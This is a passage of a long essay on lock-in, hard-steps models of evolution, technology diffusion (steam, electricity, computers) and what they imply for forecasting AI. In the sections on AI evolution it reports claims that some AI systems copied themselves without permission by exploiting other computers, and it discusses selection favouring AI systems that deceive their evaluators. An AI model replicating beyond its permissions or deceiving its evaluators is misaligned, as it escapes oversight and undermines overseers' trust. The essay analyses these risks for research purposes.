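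In the simple urn, both colours nearly always survive, but Arthur also showed how one technology can take the whole market. Suppose engineers choose one at a time between two designs, A and B, and each engineer is equally likely to be a fan of either. Fans of A value it 10 points more than B, and fans of B do the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a design adds one point to its value for everybody. At first all the engineers pick their favourite, and the gap between the designs grows and shrinks at random. But once one design is 11 adopters ahead, even the other's fans prefer it, and everyone chooses it from then on.

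This is lock-in, and with these numbers it happens after 121 adopters on average, with each design winning half the time. An observer who knew every engineer's taste, but not the order they would arrive in, could predict that one design would take over and roughly when, but could guess which one no better than chance.

### The case of the keyboard

The economic historian Paul David made QWERTY the standard example of lock-in when he wrote about it in 1985. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners developed the layout in the early 1870s, and David says they did so partly to stop the metal arms that carried the letters from jamming. Manufacturers later solved the jamming in other ways, but by then the layout had a small lead. David estimated that only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed at the start of the 1880s, far fewer than were produced in the boom that followed.

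Touch typing then turned the small lead into a large one. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging the keys was cheap, so the other makers switched to QWERTY. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a rival layout that he said was much faster. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed paid for retraining within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, and David concluded that the market had standardized too early on the wrong system.

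Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in their 1990 article "The Fable of the Keys". They found that the Navy had not compared the keyboards on equal terms, and that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war. In a 1956 government test, typists needed about 100 hours or more to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard, and then improved less with further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters dispute that test too. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that early typewriter makers competed hard, and that machines with different layouts won public speed contests. They thought QWERTY had survived because it was about as good as the alternatives.

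Their argument about speed was the stronger one. If Dvorak's keyboard really repaid the cost of learning it within ten days, many firms would have had an obvious reason to switch. If it is instead 5% faster and takes 100 hours to learn, someone who types for 1,000 hours a year would need about two years to break even, which would explain why most people never bother.

But this supports David on predictability. If several layouts were about equally good, an observer in 1870 could not have told from the layouts which one would win. Lock-in then does society little harm, but the outcome is still an accident. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that QWERTY is weak evidence of a costly mistake, not that it was bound to win. The history does suggest a limit on how bad an accidental winner can be, because people have a strong reason to pay to switch to a much better rival.

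### From flasks and songs to whole economies

Blount and colleagues warn that natural selection "has no clear analog in human history". Selection pushes populations in the same direction for thousands of generations, as long as the environment stays the same. Competition between firms has a similar effect, but what counts as success keeps changing, and wars or governments can override competition. These differences are a reason to expect economies to converge less than bacteria do.

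Foresight is a reason to expect reruns of technological history to converge more than reruns of evolution. The bacteria that evolved to use citrate first needed several mutations that had nothing to do with citrate, and natural selection couldn't aim for them. People can put up with years of useless intermediate steps if they expect a reward at the end, as Watt and his backers did before his engine earned anything. Inventors looking for the same thing also often find it independently, as the record of multiple discovery shows.

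Songs also differ from machines because they have little value apart from what people think of them. A steam engine's owner can see whether it drains the mine and weigh the coal it burns. When machines differ greatly in performance, the winner should be easier to predict than the winning song. Keyboards, railway gauges and other standards are closer to the middling songs, because much of their value comes from other people using them.

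Each flask and each Music Lab world was also isolated from the others, whereas events in one country can affect other countries. If the citrate users in one flask could have spread to the other eleven, all twelve would soon have turned cloudy, and a biologist who saw only the final result might have thought the trait was inevitable.

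## Rare events in the history of life

After more than 80,000 generations in Lenski's flasks, the bacteria are still bacteria. Life as a whole has changed far more than that in nearly four billion years, and much of the change came in a few large steps that nobody can rerun. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight of them, which they called major transitions:

1. Replicating molecules gathered inside compartments.
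2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA took over from RNA as the store of genetic information, and proteins took over most of the chemical work.
4. Simple cells combined into complex ones with a nucleus.
5. Sexual reproduction began.
6. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies, as ants do.
8. Primate societies became human societies, with language.

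Each of these changed how living things store information and pass it on. In most of them, things that had reproduced independently could then reproduce only as part of something larger. The mitochondria that power our cells, for instance, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live alone. Language doesn't fit this pattern, because people in a society still have their own children. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey therefore separates changes that affect only information from those that also create a new kind of individual.

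An evolutionary change can count as a major transition without having been unlikely or a step towards humans. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that the modern definition of a major transition includes colonies of naked mole-rats but leaves out the kind of photosynthesis that filled the air with oxygen. Estimating how improbable our own history was therefore requires a different list of events.

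### Why unlikely steps tend to be evenly spaced

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of about ten billion years, when the Earth was about five billion years old. This was a coincidence, because the time intelligent life takes to evolve has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star. If it usually took far less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. On nearly all planets, the star would then die before intelligent life evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would take a time comparable to the star's lifetime.

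He suggested that our ancestors had passed one or more "hard steps", each of them essential and each unlikely in the time allowed. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen. (The chance in twelve throws is about 24%.)

Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a window of length T, each with a small, constant hazard rate:

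1. Because the rates are so low, each step is about as likely to happen in one year of the window as in any other.
2. The probability of any particular set of dates, in the right order, is therefore roughly the product of the n hazard rates, whatever the dates are.
3. So among the planets that succeed, all such sets of dates are about equally likely, as if someone had dropped n points at random on a line of length T.
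4. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of T/(n + 1), including the piece left over at the end.

When four steps are all completed within five billion years, they happen on average after one, two, three and four billion years, with a billion years left over. If each step would take 50 billion years on average, the chance of completing all four in time is about (5/50)⁴ ÷ 4!, or four in a million. If one step took a hundred times longer, only about four planets in a hundred million would complete them all, but the dates of the steps on those planets would look the same. The economist Robin Hanson noticed this in 1998, and his *New Hard Steps Results* calls it non-intuitive.

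The inhabitants of a successful planet therefore can't tell from the dates which hard step was the hardest, and can't easily tell a hard step from an easy one. In the four-step example, the first step has a 34% chance of happening within half a billion years, however improbable it was. An easy step that normally takes 100 million years would happen that soon 99% of the time, so an early start for life favours the easy explanation by only about three to one. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes a more optimistic argument from 2002, which uses how quickly life began on Earth to estimate its probability elsewhere. But planets where life never began have no observers, so they are missing from the evidence.

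Carter at first proposed only one or two hard steps, because with more, humans would probably have appeared closer to the end of the Sun's life. Later models suggest that the brightening Sun will end most life on Earth much sooner, in one to two billion years. If the window for life on Earth is 5.6 billion years long, humans appeared 82% of the way through it. On average, the last of n hard steps comes n/(n + 1) of the way through the window, which is 80% for four steps and 83% for five. Carter's revised estimate was five steps, or six if life began on Mars. Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?* gives a range of roughly three to nine.

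Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The shortest gap between them is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion. These gaps are, if anything, too even for the model, which predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets. Under the model, any one planet has only about a 10% chance that the longest of the four gaps between five hard steps is less than three times the shortest. The gaps may be this even partly because Hanson and others had proposed even spacing as a test of what counts as a hard step, so a list that passes the test isn't independent evidence for the model.

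### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been "greatly delayed" if the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth couldn't have supported us much earlier. The air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, so they could not have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's oxygen, so an industry that burns fuel was also impossible until oxygen reached that level.

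This explains the delay but not why each step seems to have happened only once. If complex cells were likely to evolve once the air was suitable, several groups should have evolved them. The first group to succeed at each step may have prevented others from succeeding. The first microbes to produce oxygen may have spread so widely that no competitor had time to develop the chemistry. Life may also have prevented a second origin of life, since the oxygen it produced destroyed the conditions in which life began.

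The other possibility is that several groups succeeded and all but one died out. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. The descendants of that event include more than 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently, about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, we could not have learned about the event from any fossils they left. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to be very old, as we would expect if evidence of other cases is lost over time.

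These arguments show that a unique event need not have been unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the steps were easy. The air has had enough oxygen for humans for about 400 million years, so oxygen can't explain why we appeared only at the end of that time. The explanation also works only if the rise of oxygen was itself likely. If it was a fluke, the hard step was geological instead of biological, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge. They present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have refuted him.

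Three kinds of evidence could help to decide between them:

| Evidence | If the steps were hard | If they waited for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Time from suitable conditions to the step | Often very long | Usually short |
| Signs of independent origins | None | Some, unless time has erased them |
| Old, Earth-like planets elsewhere | Oxygen from living things is rare | Oxygen from living things is common |

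So far the results are unclear. Animals probably need 0.1–1% of today's oxygen level. By some estimates the air contained that much hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, and by others only shortly before. Other planets would provide the best test because their histories are independent of Earth's, but telescopes are only beginning to measure their atmospheres.

A third explanation is that disasters kept setting evolution back. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include disasters that can undo a step. This can make the steps come faster on the planets that complete them all, because a planet where evolution is slow is likely to suffer another disaster before it finishes.

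### Two readings of the Industrial Revolution's date

Industry appeared roughly ten thousand years after farming, which is very quick by the standards of evolution. Under Carter's model, this short gap doesn't show that industry was easy to develop once people had farms. If industry depended on several improbable steps, most worlds with farming would never industrialise, and the few that did might do so about as long after farming as we did.

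But two parts of the model apply poorly to technological transitions. The first is its selection effect, which is strong in biology because nobody would exist to ask the question if a step had failed. People could have asked about economic growth even if industrialization had never happened, and Adam Smith and Malthus did ask about its future before anyone knew that it would last. The second is the deadline, which makes hard steps look evenly spaced because they all have to happen before it. Nothing was about to make industry impossible in 1800. Without a deadline, a long wait is evidence of a low hazard rate, as it was for the spinning jenny.

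The rival account fits farming well. Modern humans had existed for about 300,000 years when the last ice age ended, some 11,700 years ago. Separate groups began farming independently over the next several thousand years, as one would expect if many groups were capable of it but the climate had prevented it.

The probability of the Industrial Revolution is harder to judge because other countries could copy Britain's machines and had no reason to reinvent them, much as the first oxygen producers may have prevented others from evolving. The fact that industrialization began independently only in Britain is therefore weak evidence that it was improbable. Near misses are more informative, and France had several. Senot's screw-cutting lathe somewhat resembles *Paulinella* in that both were independent successes with little later effect. Historians know of the lathe only because it was recent enough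 to leave a record.

If industrialization did have to wait for certain conditions, a forecaster could in principle have watched for them. But they would have needed to know which conditions mattered, and historians still disagree about how much coal, wages and skills did.

### Innovations that arrived too early

Some innovations exist long before they matter. The biologist Andreas Wagner calls them "sleeping beauties". Grasses were growing before the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, but grasslands didn't cover large parts of the Earth until about 40 million years later, when the climate had become cooler and drier. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years. A few evolved to glide or swim, but hardly any grew larger than a badger until an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs they competed with.

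Oxygen-producing microbes may be another example. Geologists disagree about whether they evolved just before oxygen began to build up in the air or hundreds of millions of years earlier. If they evolved early, oxygen built up only after something else changed, perhaps volcanic activity or the Earth's crust.

In such cases, knowing when an innovation appeared is little help in predicting when it will have effects. How predictable the effects are depends on what else has to happen first. Someone who knew about grasses and could see the climate drying might have expected grasslands to spread, but studying mammals or dinosaurs would not have helped anyone predict the asteroid.

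Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, also became important long after they were invented. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but they came to dominate AI only after 2012, when researchers had fast graphics chips and very large collections of data. Computing power had been growing steadily for decades, so this change in conditions was more like a gradually drying climate than a sudden asteroid impact. But nobody has a list of the innovations that could still become important when conditions change, or of those that never mattered.

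### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Several biologists apply the concept of a major transition to AI. In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they formed the complex cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes this proposal as speculative but lists early signs, such as people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

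In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that humans and AI could only go through such a transition if they varied, reproduced and passed on their traits as a unit. Today's language models don't meet this condition because companies update and retrain them, but they have no offspring. If every child received an AI system copied from the ones the parents had used, natural selection could favour some human–AI pairs over others. Rainey also imagines companies that store their routines in an AI system, which people could copy to found similar companies. Humans might not end up in charge of such a partnership. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, for example, lost most of its genes and now works under the control of the nucleus.

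The mechanism would apply to anything that met Rainey's conditions, but so far nothing does. Growing dependence on AI resembles an evolutionary transition but isn't enough to show that one is happening, since people depend on electricity too. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks similarly argues in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that the growing complexity of AI and the use of many AI agents in teams resemble past transitions, but that such trends also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

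Selection between families would also be slow. Ten human generations take 250 to 300 years, while companies replace their AI models within months, so the family version of the theory is almost no help in forecasting AI over the coming decades. The version about companies is more relevant because companies could reproduce much faster than families.

### Could AI systems evolve by themselves?

In 2026 Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels warned that AI systems might soon evolve in Darwin's sense and start a new major transition. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems get copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems spread without anyone's control. A computer simulation called Tierra showed on a small scale what the ecosystem scenario could look like. Its self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites.

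In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks AI is nowhere near it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programs that rewrite their own code, keeps or discards versions mainly by their scores on coding tests that people chose. He compares this to breeding corn, and notes that decades of selecting chess programs for skill have not made them harder to control. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, had already argued that the grave danger would come if AIs "end up 'going feral'" and reproduce without supervision.

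In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that some AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Natural selection requires copying, but the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread.

How far biology can predict the outcome is a separate matter. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a standard result in genetics:

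change in average fitness = (variance of fitness ÷ average fitness) + average change from parent to offspring

Fitness here means reproductive success, which for AI depends on how much computing power people give to a system's successors. Suppose half of all systems have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection alone raises the average to 2.5. But if each system designs successors that are one unit less fit than itself, the average falls to 1.5.

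Mutations in living things are usually small and random, so the last term tends to be small. An AI system that designs its successor could make a very large change, for better or worse. Harris shows that fitness may then not rise at all. But it reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of copies of itself. The model is only a first attempt, because it leaves out communication between AI systems.

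One of its results is a problem for Boudry because it applies even when people do the breeding. If a system can gain more computing power either by being useful or by deceiving its evaluators, selection will favour both usefulness and deception. Boudry responds to such worries by arguing that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, but this removes only the deception they catch. Harris suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would help if the systems couldn't cheat on them.

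Selection is therefore the part of biology that carries over best, since it works on anything that copies itself with inherited differences. The slow pace of biological evolution and its reliance on random mutation don't carry over.

### What human evolution says about sudden progress

An older argument uses human evolution to predict how suddenly AI will improve. Humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago, and a human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase its abilities, and that AI's abilities could jump in the same way.

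Paul Christiano, who also took part in the debate about long-run growth, replied that evolution had not been selecting for engineering ability. Chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because their ancestors gained little from being good at it. AI developers try to make systems useful at every stage, so he expected weaker systems to have large effects before stronger ones arrived. This is a good objection because it identifies a difference in mechanism. The traits favored by natural selection changed, while AI developers' goal has stayed much the same.

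Culture weakens the analogy further. People had modern brains long before anyone farmed, so a large part of the gap between us and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that built up over generations. Language models learn from that knowledge from the start, so they can't make the same leap by discovering it later. They might make a different leap if many copies could pool what they learned, but we can't estimate its size from human evolution.

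Carter's selection effect applies fully to the evolution of intelligence, since only an intelligent species could ask how hard intelligence was to evolve. One part of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast estimates how much computing power AI needs from the amount evolution used. The selection effect also affects estimates like this, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck as well as that computation.

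Other animals provide evidence without this problem, because we would exist whether or not they had become clever. Crows and octopuses both use tools, and their last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm, so problem-solving seems to have evolved separately in each. But as far as anyone knows, technology that keeps building on itself has appeared only once, so we can't compare cases to learn whether that change is usually sudden.

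## How electricity, computers and the internet spread

Technology as a whole has only one history, but individual technologies have spread through many industries and countries, and people often recorded how many machines were in use. These counts measure diffusion, a technology's spread from first use to general use. The most useful cases for forecasting AI are general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which people use across the economy and which prompt further inventions.

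### Steam after Watt

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but for sixty years steam did almost nothing for British productivity as a whole. Crafts estimates how much it added to the yearly growth of output per worker:

| Period | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1850 | 1850–1870 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

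Economists calculate figures like these by multiplying the growth in the number of machines by the machines' share of national income, then adding an amount for improvements in the machines. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the details for steam engines other than locomotives. From 1800 to 1830, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but engines accounted for only 0.4% of national income, so this growth added only about 0.02 percentage points (0.004 × 3.9). From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew at the same rate, but engines accounted for 2.2% of national income, so the growth added about 0.09 points.

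Steam's share stayed small for so long because steam power was expensive. A horsepower cost a typical Lancashire cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and in 1830 Britain still got no more power from steam than from water. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Most of the saving came from high-pressure steam, which needs less coal for the same work. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, had used high pressure early in the 19th century, but it didn't pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms used almost none.

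Much of the eventual gain came from railways. In the 2003 estimates, railways account for 0.16 of the 0.20 points in 1830–1850 and about two thirds of the total in the next twenty years. Erasmus Darwin had predicted the locomotive in 1791, but he would have had trouble predicting when it would affect the economy, because the cost of steam power would soon stop falling for thirty years.

These estimates leave out indirect effects, such as factories growing larger and moving closer together. Crafts thinks these came mostly after 1850, so including them would make the delay look even longer. The method also can't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, since people would have built more water wheels and canals.

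### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Thomas Edison's company opened its first public power stations in the early 1880s. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), electricity probably first drove machines in an American factory in 1883. But at the end of that decade, electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the power driving factory machinery. Their share was about 5% in 1899, 11% in 1904, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

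Paul David, the historian of the QWERTY keyboard, explained in 1990 why factories gained so little from electricity at first. Owners had fitted motors into buildings designed for steam. Devine describes how the layout changed:

1. **Line shafts.** A steam engine or water wheel turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from it to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.
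2. **Electric line shafts.** Owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors were in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.
3. **Group drive.** Several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines.
4. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, so the shafts and belts could go.

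The large gains came with unit drive. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and change one department without stopping the others. But an owner with a sound steam-driven mill had little reason to knock it down. If one factory in forty wears out each year, replacing half of them takes twenty years.

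The productivity gains were large when they came. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) reports that for about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so the cause must have affected most of manufacturing.

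Electricity was one of several such causes. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to get more output from each worker. Electricity from large regional power stations had also become much cheaper, and the 1920s were a good time to raise money for new factories. Some industries that used a lot of power and were close to hydroelectric plants had already benefited from electricity by the early 1900s.

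Engineers in the 1890s already knew the problems with long shafts, and some recommended separate motors for groups of machines. A well-informed observer could therefore have predicted a good deal about how factories would use electric motors. Predicting when they would adopt them was much harder, because that depended on a war, immigration law and how long old buildings lasted.

### Solow's paradox

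Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. American companies bought them in large numbers in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth stayed low. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that the delay was normal. He points out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that computers had spread through American business by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through factories by 1900.

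Productivity growth then rose sharply. Crafts reprints estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming, which can be combined as follows:

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Part due to computers, software and telecoms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

On these figures, information technology accounts for all of the rise in the late 1990s and half of the growth in 1974–1990, the period Solow was complaining about. Its contribution in 1974–1990 was larger than steam's at its peak, even after allowing for the more generous way American statisticians measured falling computer prices. Crafts concludes in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

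David was right that productivity growth would recover, but his comparison with electricity was much less useful for predicting when, because the answer depends on when you start counting. Electricity took roughly forty years to go from the first power stations to the surge of the 1920s. Forty years from the first commercial computers, in 1951, is 1991, while forty years from the first microprocessor is 2011. The comparison also didn't show how long the recovery would last. American productivity growth fell back to about 1.5% a year after the mid-2000s, although the internet and smartphones were still spreading.

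In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) asked why productivity would lag behind a useful technology such as AI. They developed an answer that they call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology must also redesign jobs, retrain staff and write new procedures. This work is an investment, but official statistics mostly count it as a cost.

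Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, or $10 million in total. For two years, ten of them redesign the company's work around new software. Measured output falls to $9 million and the company looks 10% less productive, although it is building something valuable. In the third year the ten return to production and output reaches $12 million. The company now looks 20% more productive than at the start, but part of this gain is the return on two years of unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

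The explanation is plausible, and it fits the rebuilt factories of the 1920s well. But it makes low productivity compatible with almost any forecast. Ten workers who spend two years on a useless redesign cause the same dip in productivity as ten who spend two years on a good one, and David warned that companies can put resources into "blind alleys". A forecaster who relies on the J-curve therefore needs to give a date by which the gains should appear.

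### Minitel and the Fifth Generation project

The histories of steam and electricity mainly show how hard it is to predict when a technology will produce benefits. In the digital age, people also made well-known mistakes about who would lead and which machines would succeed.

In 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc warned the French president that American companies, above all IBM, could come to control the world's information networks. They urged France to combine computers with telephones. Within a few years, the state telephone service was giving away small terminals called Minitels, partly to save the cost of printing directories. By the mid-1990s, when most Americans had never been online, France had more than six million terminals and over 20,000 services. People used them to book trains, check bank accounts, shop and flirt with strangers. French officials expected to sell the system abroad,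 and in 1990 a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that France would lead in online services.

Few other countries bought Minitel, and the internet overtook it. By 2000 about 43% of Americans used the internet, but only about 14% of French people did. One reason was Minitel's design. The terminal could do little except display text and simple graphics, and the telephone company handled the billing and took a share of users' per-minute charges. On the internet, anyone could connect a computer and offer something new without a telephone company's approval. Minitel's success also gave French households less reason to buy a computer, and French companies less reason to give up a system that paid them. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said in 1997 that Minitel risked holding back newer technology.

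The planners correctly predicted that people would shop, bank and chat from home, but not which network they would use. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, but American companies built most of the largest businesses on it. France was slow to get online, but by 2010 a slightly higher share of people used the internet there than in the United States. This fits the argument from the keyboard dispute that people eventually leave a much worse standard, even when switching is difficult.

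Japan misjudged AI itself. In 1982 its trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. Japan had caught up with the West in cars and memory chips, so many people expected it to succeed again. Computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could dominate computing. The United States and Britain both started large research programmes, partly in response.

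Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992, after spending more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million). Its researchers built working machines with many processors that drew logical conclusions in parallel, but the machines couldn't hold a conversation or translate well, and almost nobody bought them. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic offered little advantage. The larger problem was the decision to base the machines on logic. The AI that eventually succeeded at language uses neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, instead of knowledge that people write out as rules.

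Cars and memory chips were a poor reference class for this project. Japanese companies had known what a good car or chip looked like, then improved it and made it more cheaply, but nobody in 1982 knew what a thinking computer would look like. The project's planners were right that AI would need many processors working at once. Japan even had an early version of the technology that eventually succeeded. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the country's public broadcaster, published a neural network for recognising images that resembles the networks that became standard thirty years later.

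Both stories show that a country with money, talent and a head start can still lose its lead by committing to one technical form too early. But they are famous because the leader lost, so they can't show how often early leaders lose. Lancashire, for example, kept its lead in cotton for more than a century.

### Whether technologies now spread faster

The broadest evidence on how fast technologies spread comes from a 2010 study by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They estimated when each technology arrived in a country from how its use there later grew. The adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, averaged 45 years.

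Adoption lags have become much shorter. They averaged more than a century for steamships and motor ships, about fifty years for electricity, about fifteen for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. Some of this fall may come from the choice of starting date. AI took more than sixty years to reach most offices if we count from Rosenblatt's perceptron in the late 1950s, but two or three if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Still, the choice of date is unlikely to explain such a large and steady fall.

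Comin and Martí Mestieri later separated when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones on arrival but have fallen further behind on intensity. Almost every country now has computers, but some have far more per person and use them for far more. They estimate that these two changes explain about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. So a technology's arrival everywhere within a few years doesn't show that it will soon change how people work everywhere.

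### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to change the economy profoundly. But they expect it to take decades, even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, because an improvement has to pass through several stages:

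- **Methods.** Researchers develop something new, such as large language models.
- **Products.** Companies turn it into something people can use, such as a code editor. A model that succeeds nine times in ten may still be too unreliable for the job.
- **Early adoption.** People learn when to use the product and when not to trust it.
- **Adaptation.** Organisations change their structure, and sometimes governments have to change the law.

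Each stage can be slow for its own reasons. In medicine, the reason is often safety. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. In other work, much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time. Self-driving cars needed two decades of this kind of learning, because nobody could safely speed it up by using thousands of cars that still drove badly.

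Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, add the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan notes that this growth doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any known task. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so a correct forecast of AI's abilities could still lead to a wrong forecast about employment.

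The essay also disputes that AI is spreading unusually quickly. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first popular products, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But chatbots were free, whereas personal computers were expensive. Most people also used AI only occasionally, and it was involved in just 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. If AI made those hours about a quarter more productive, the economy-wide gain was 0.1–0.9%.

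In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight without their using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI's software began to choose the model automatically, which counts against their argument because it shows that better product design can quickly remove some barriers.

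### How companies use AI

Newer data show much faster growth among companies. Eurostat found that 20% of European Union businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from about 8% in 2021. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) puts the growth at about 27% a year for the EU and 52% for a shorter series from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. At 27% a year, the share doubles in just under three years. But a business counts as a user if it uses AI in just one part of its work, so we can learn little from these surveys about how much work has changed.

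The best recent evidence on how deeply organisations use AI comes from OpenAI's own records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for organisations that pay for its business version grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organisations that had joined before this period also used it more, with the amount of text growing almost fourfold, doubling about every four and a half months.

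The amount of text could rise without any reorganisation of work, though, if the models simply wrote longer answers. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together, and junior staff sent many more messages than senior staff. Much of this resembles the motors at Taftville, which brought a new source of power to the old arrangement. Chatterji and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, conclude that companies are still learning how to fit AI into their work. The American companies that had adopted the product were larger than average and spent more on research, so other companies could look quite different.

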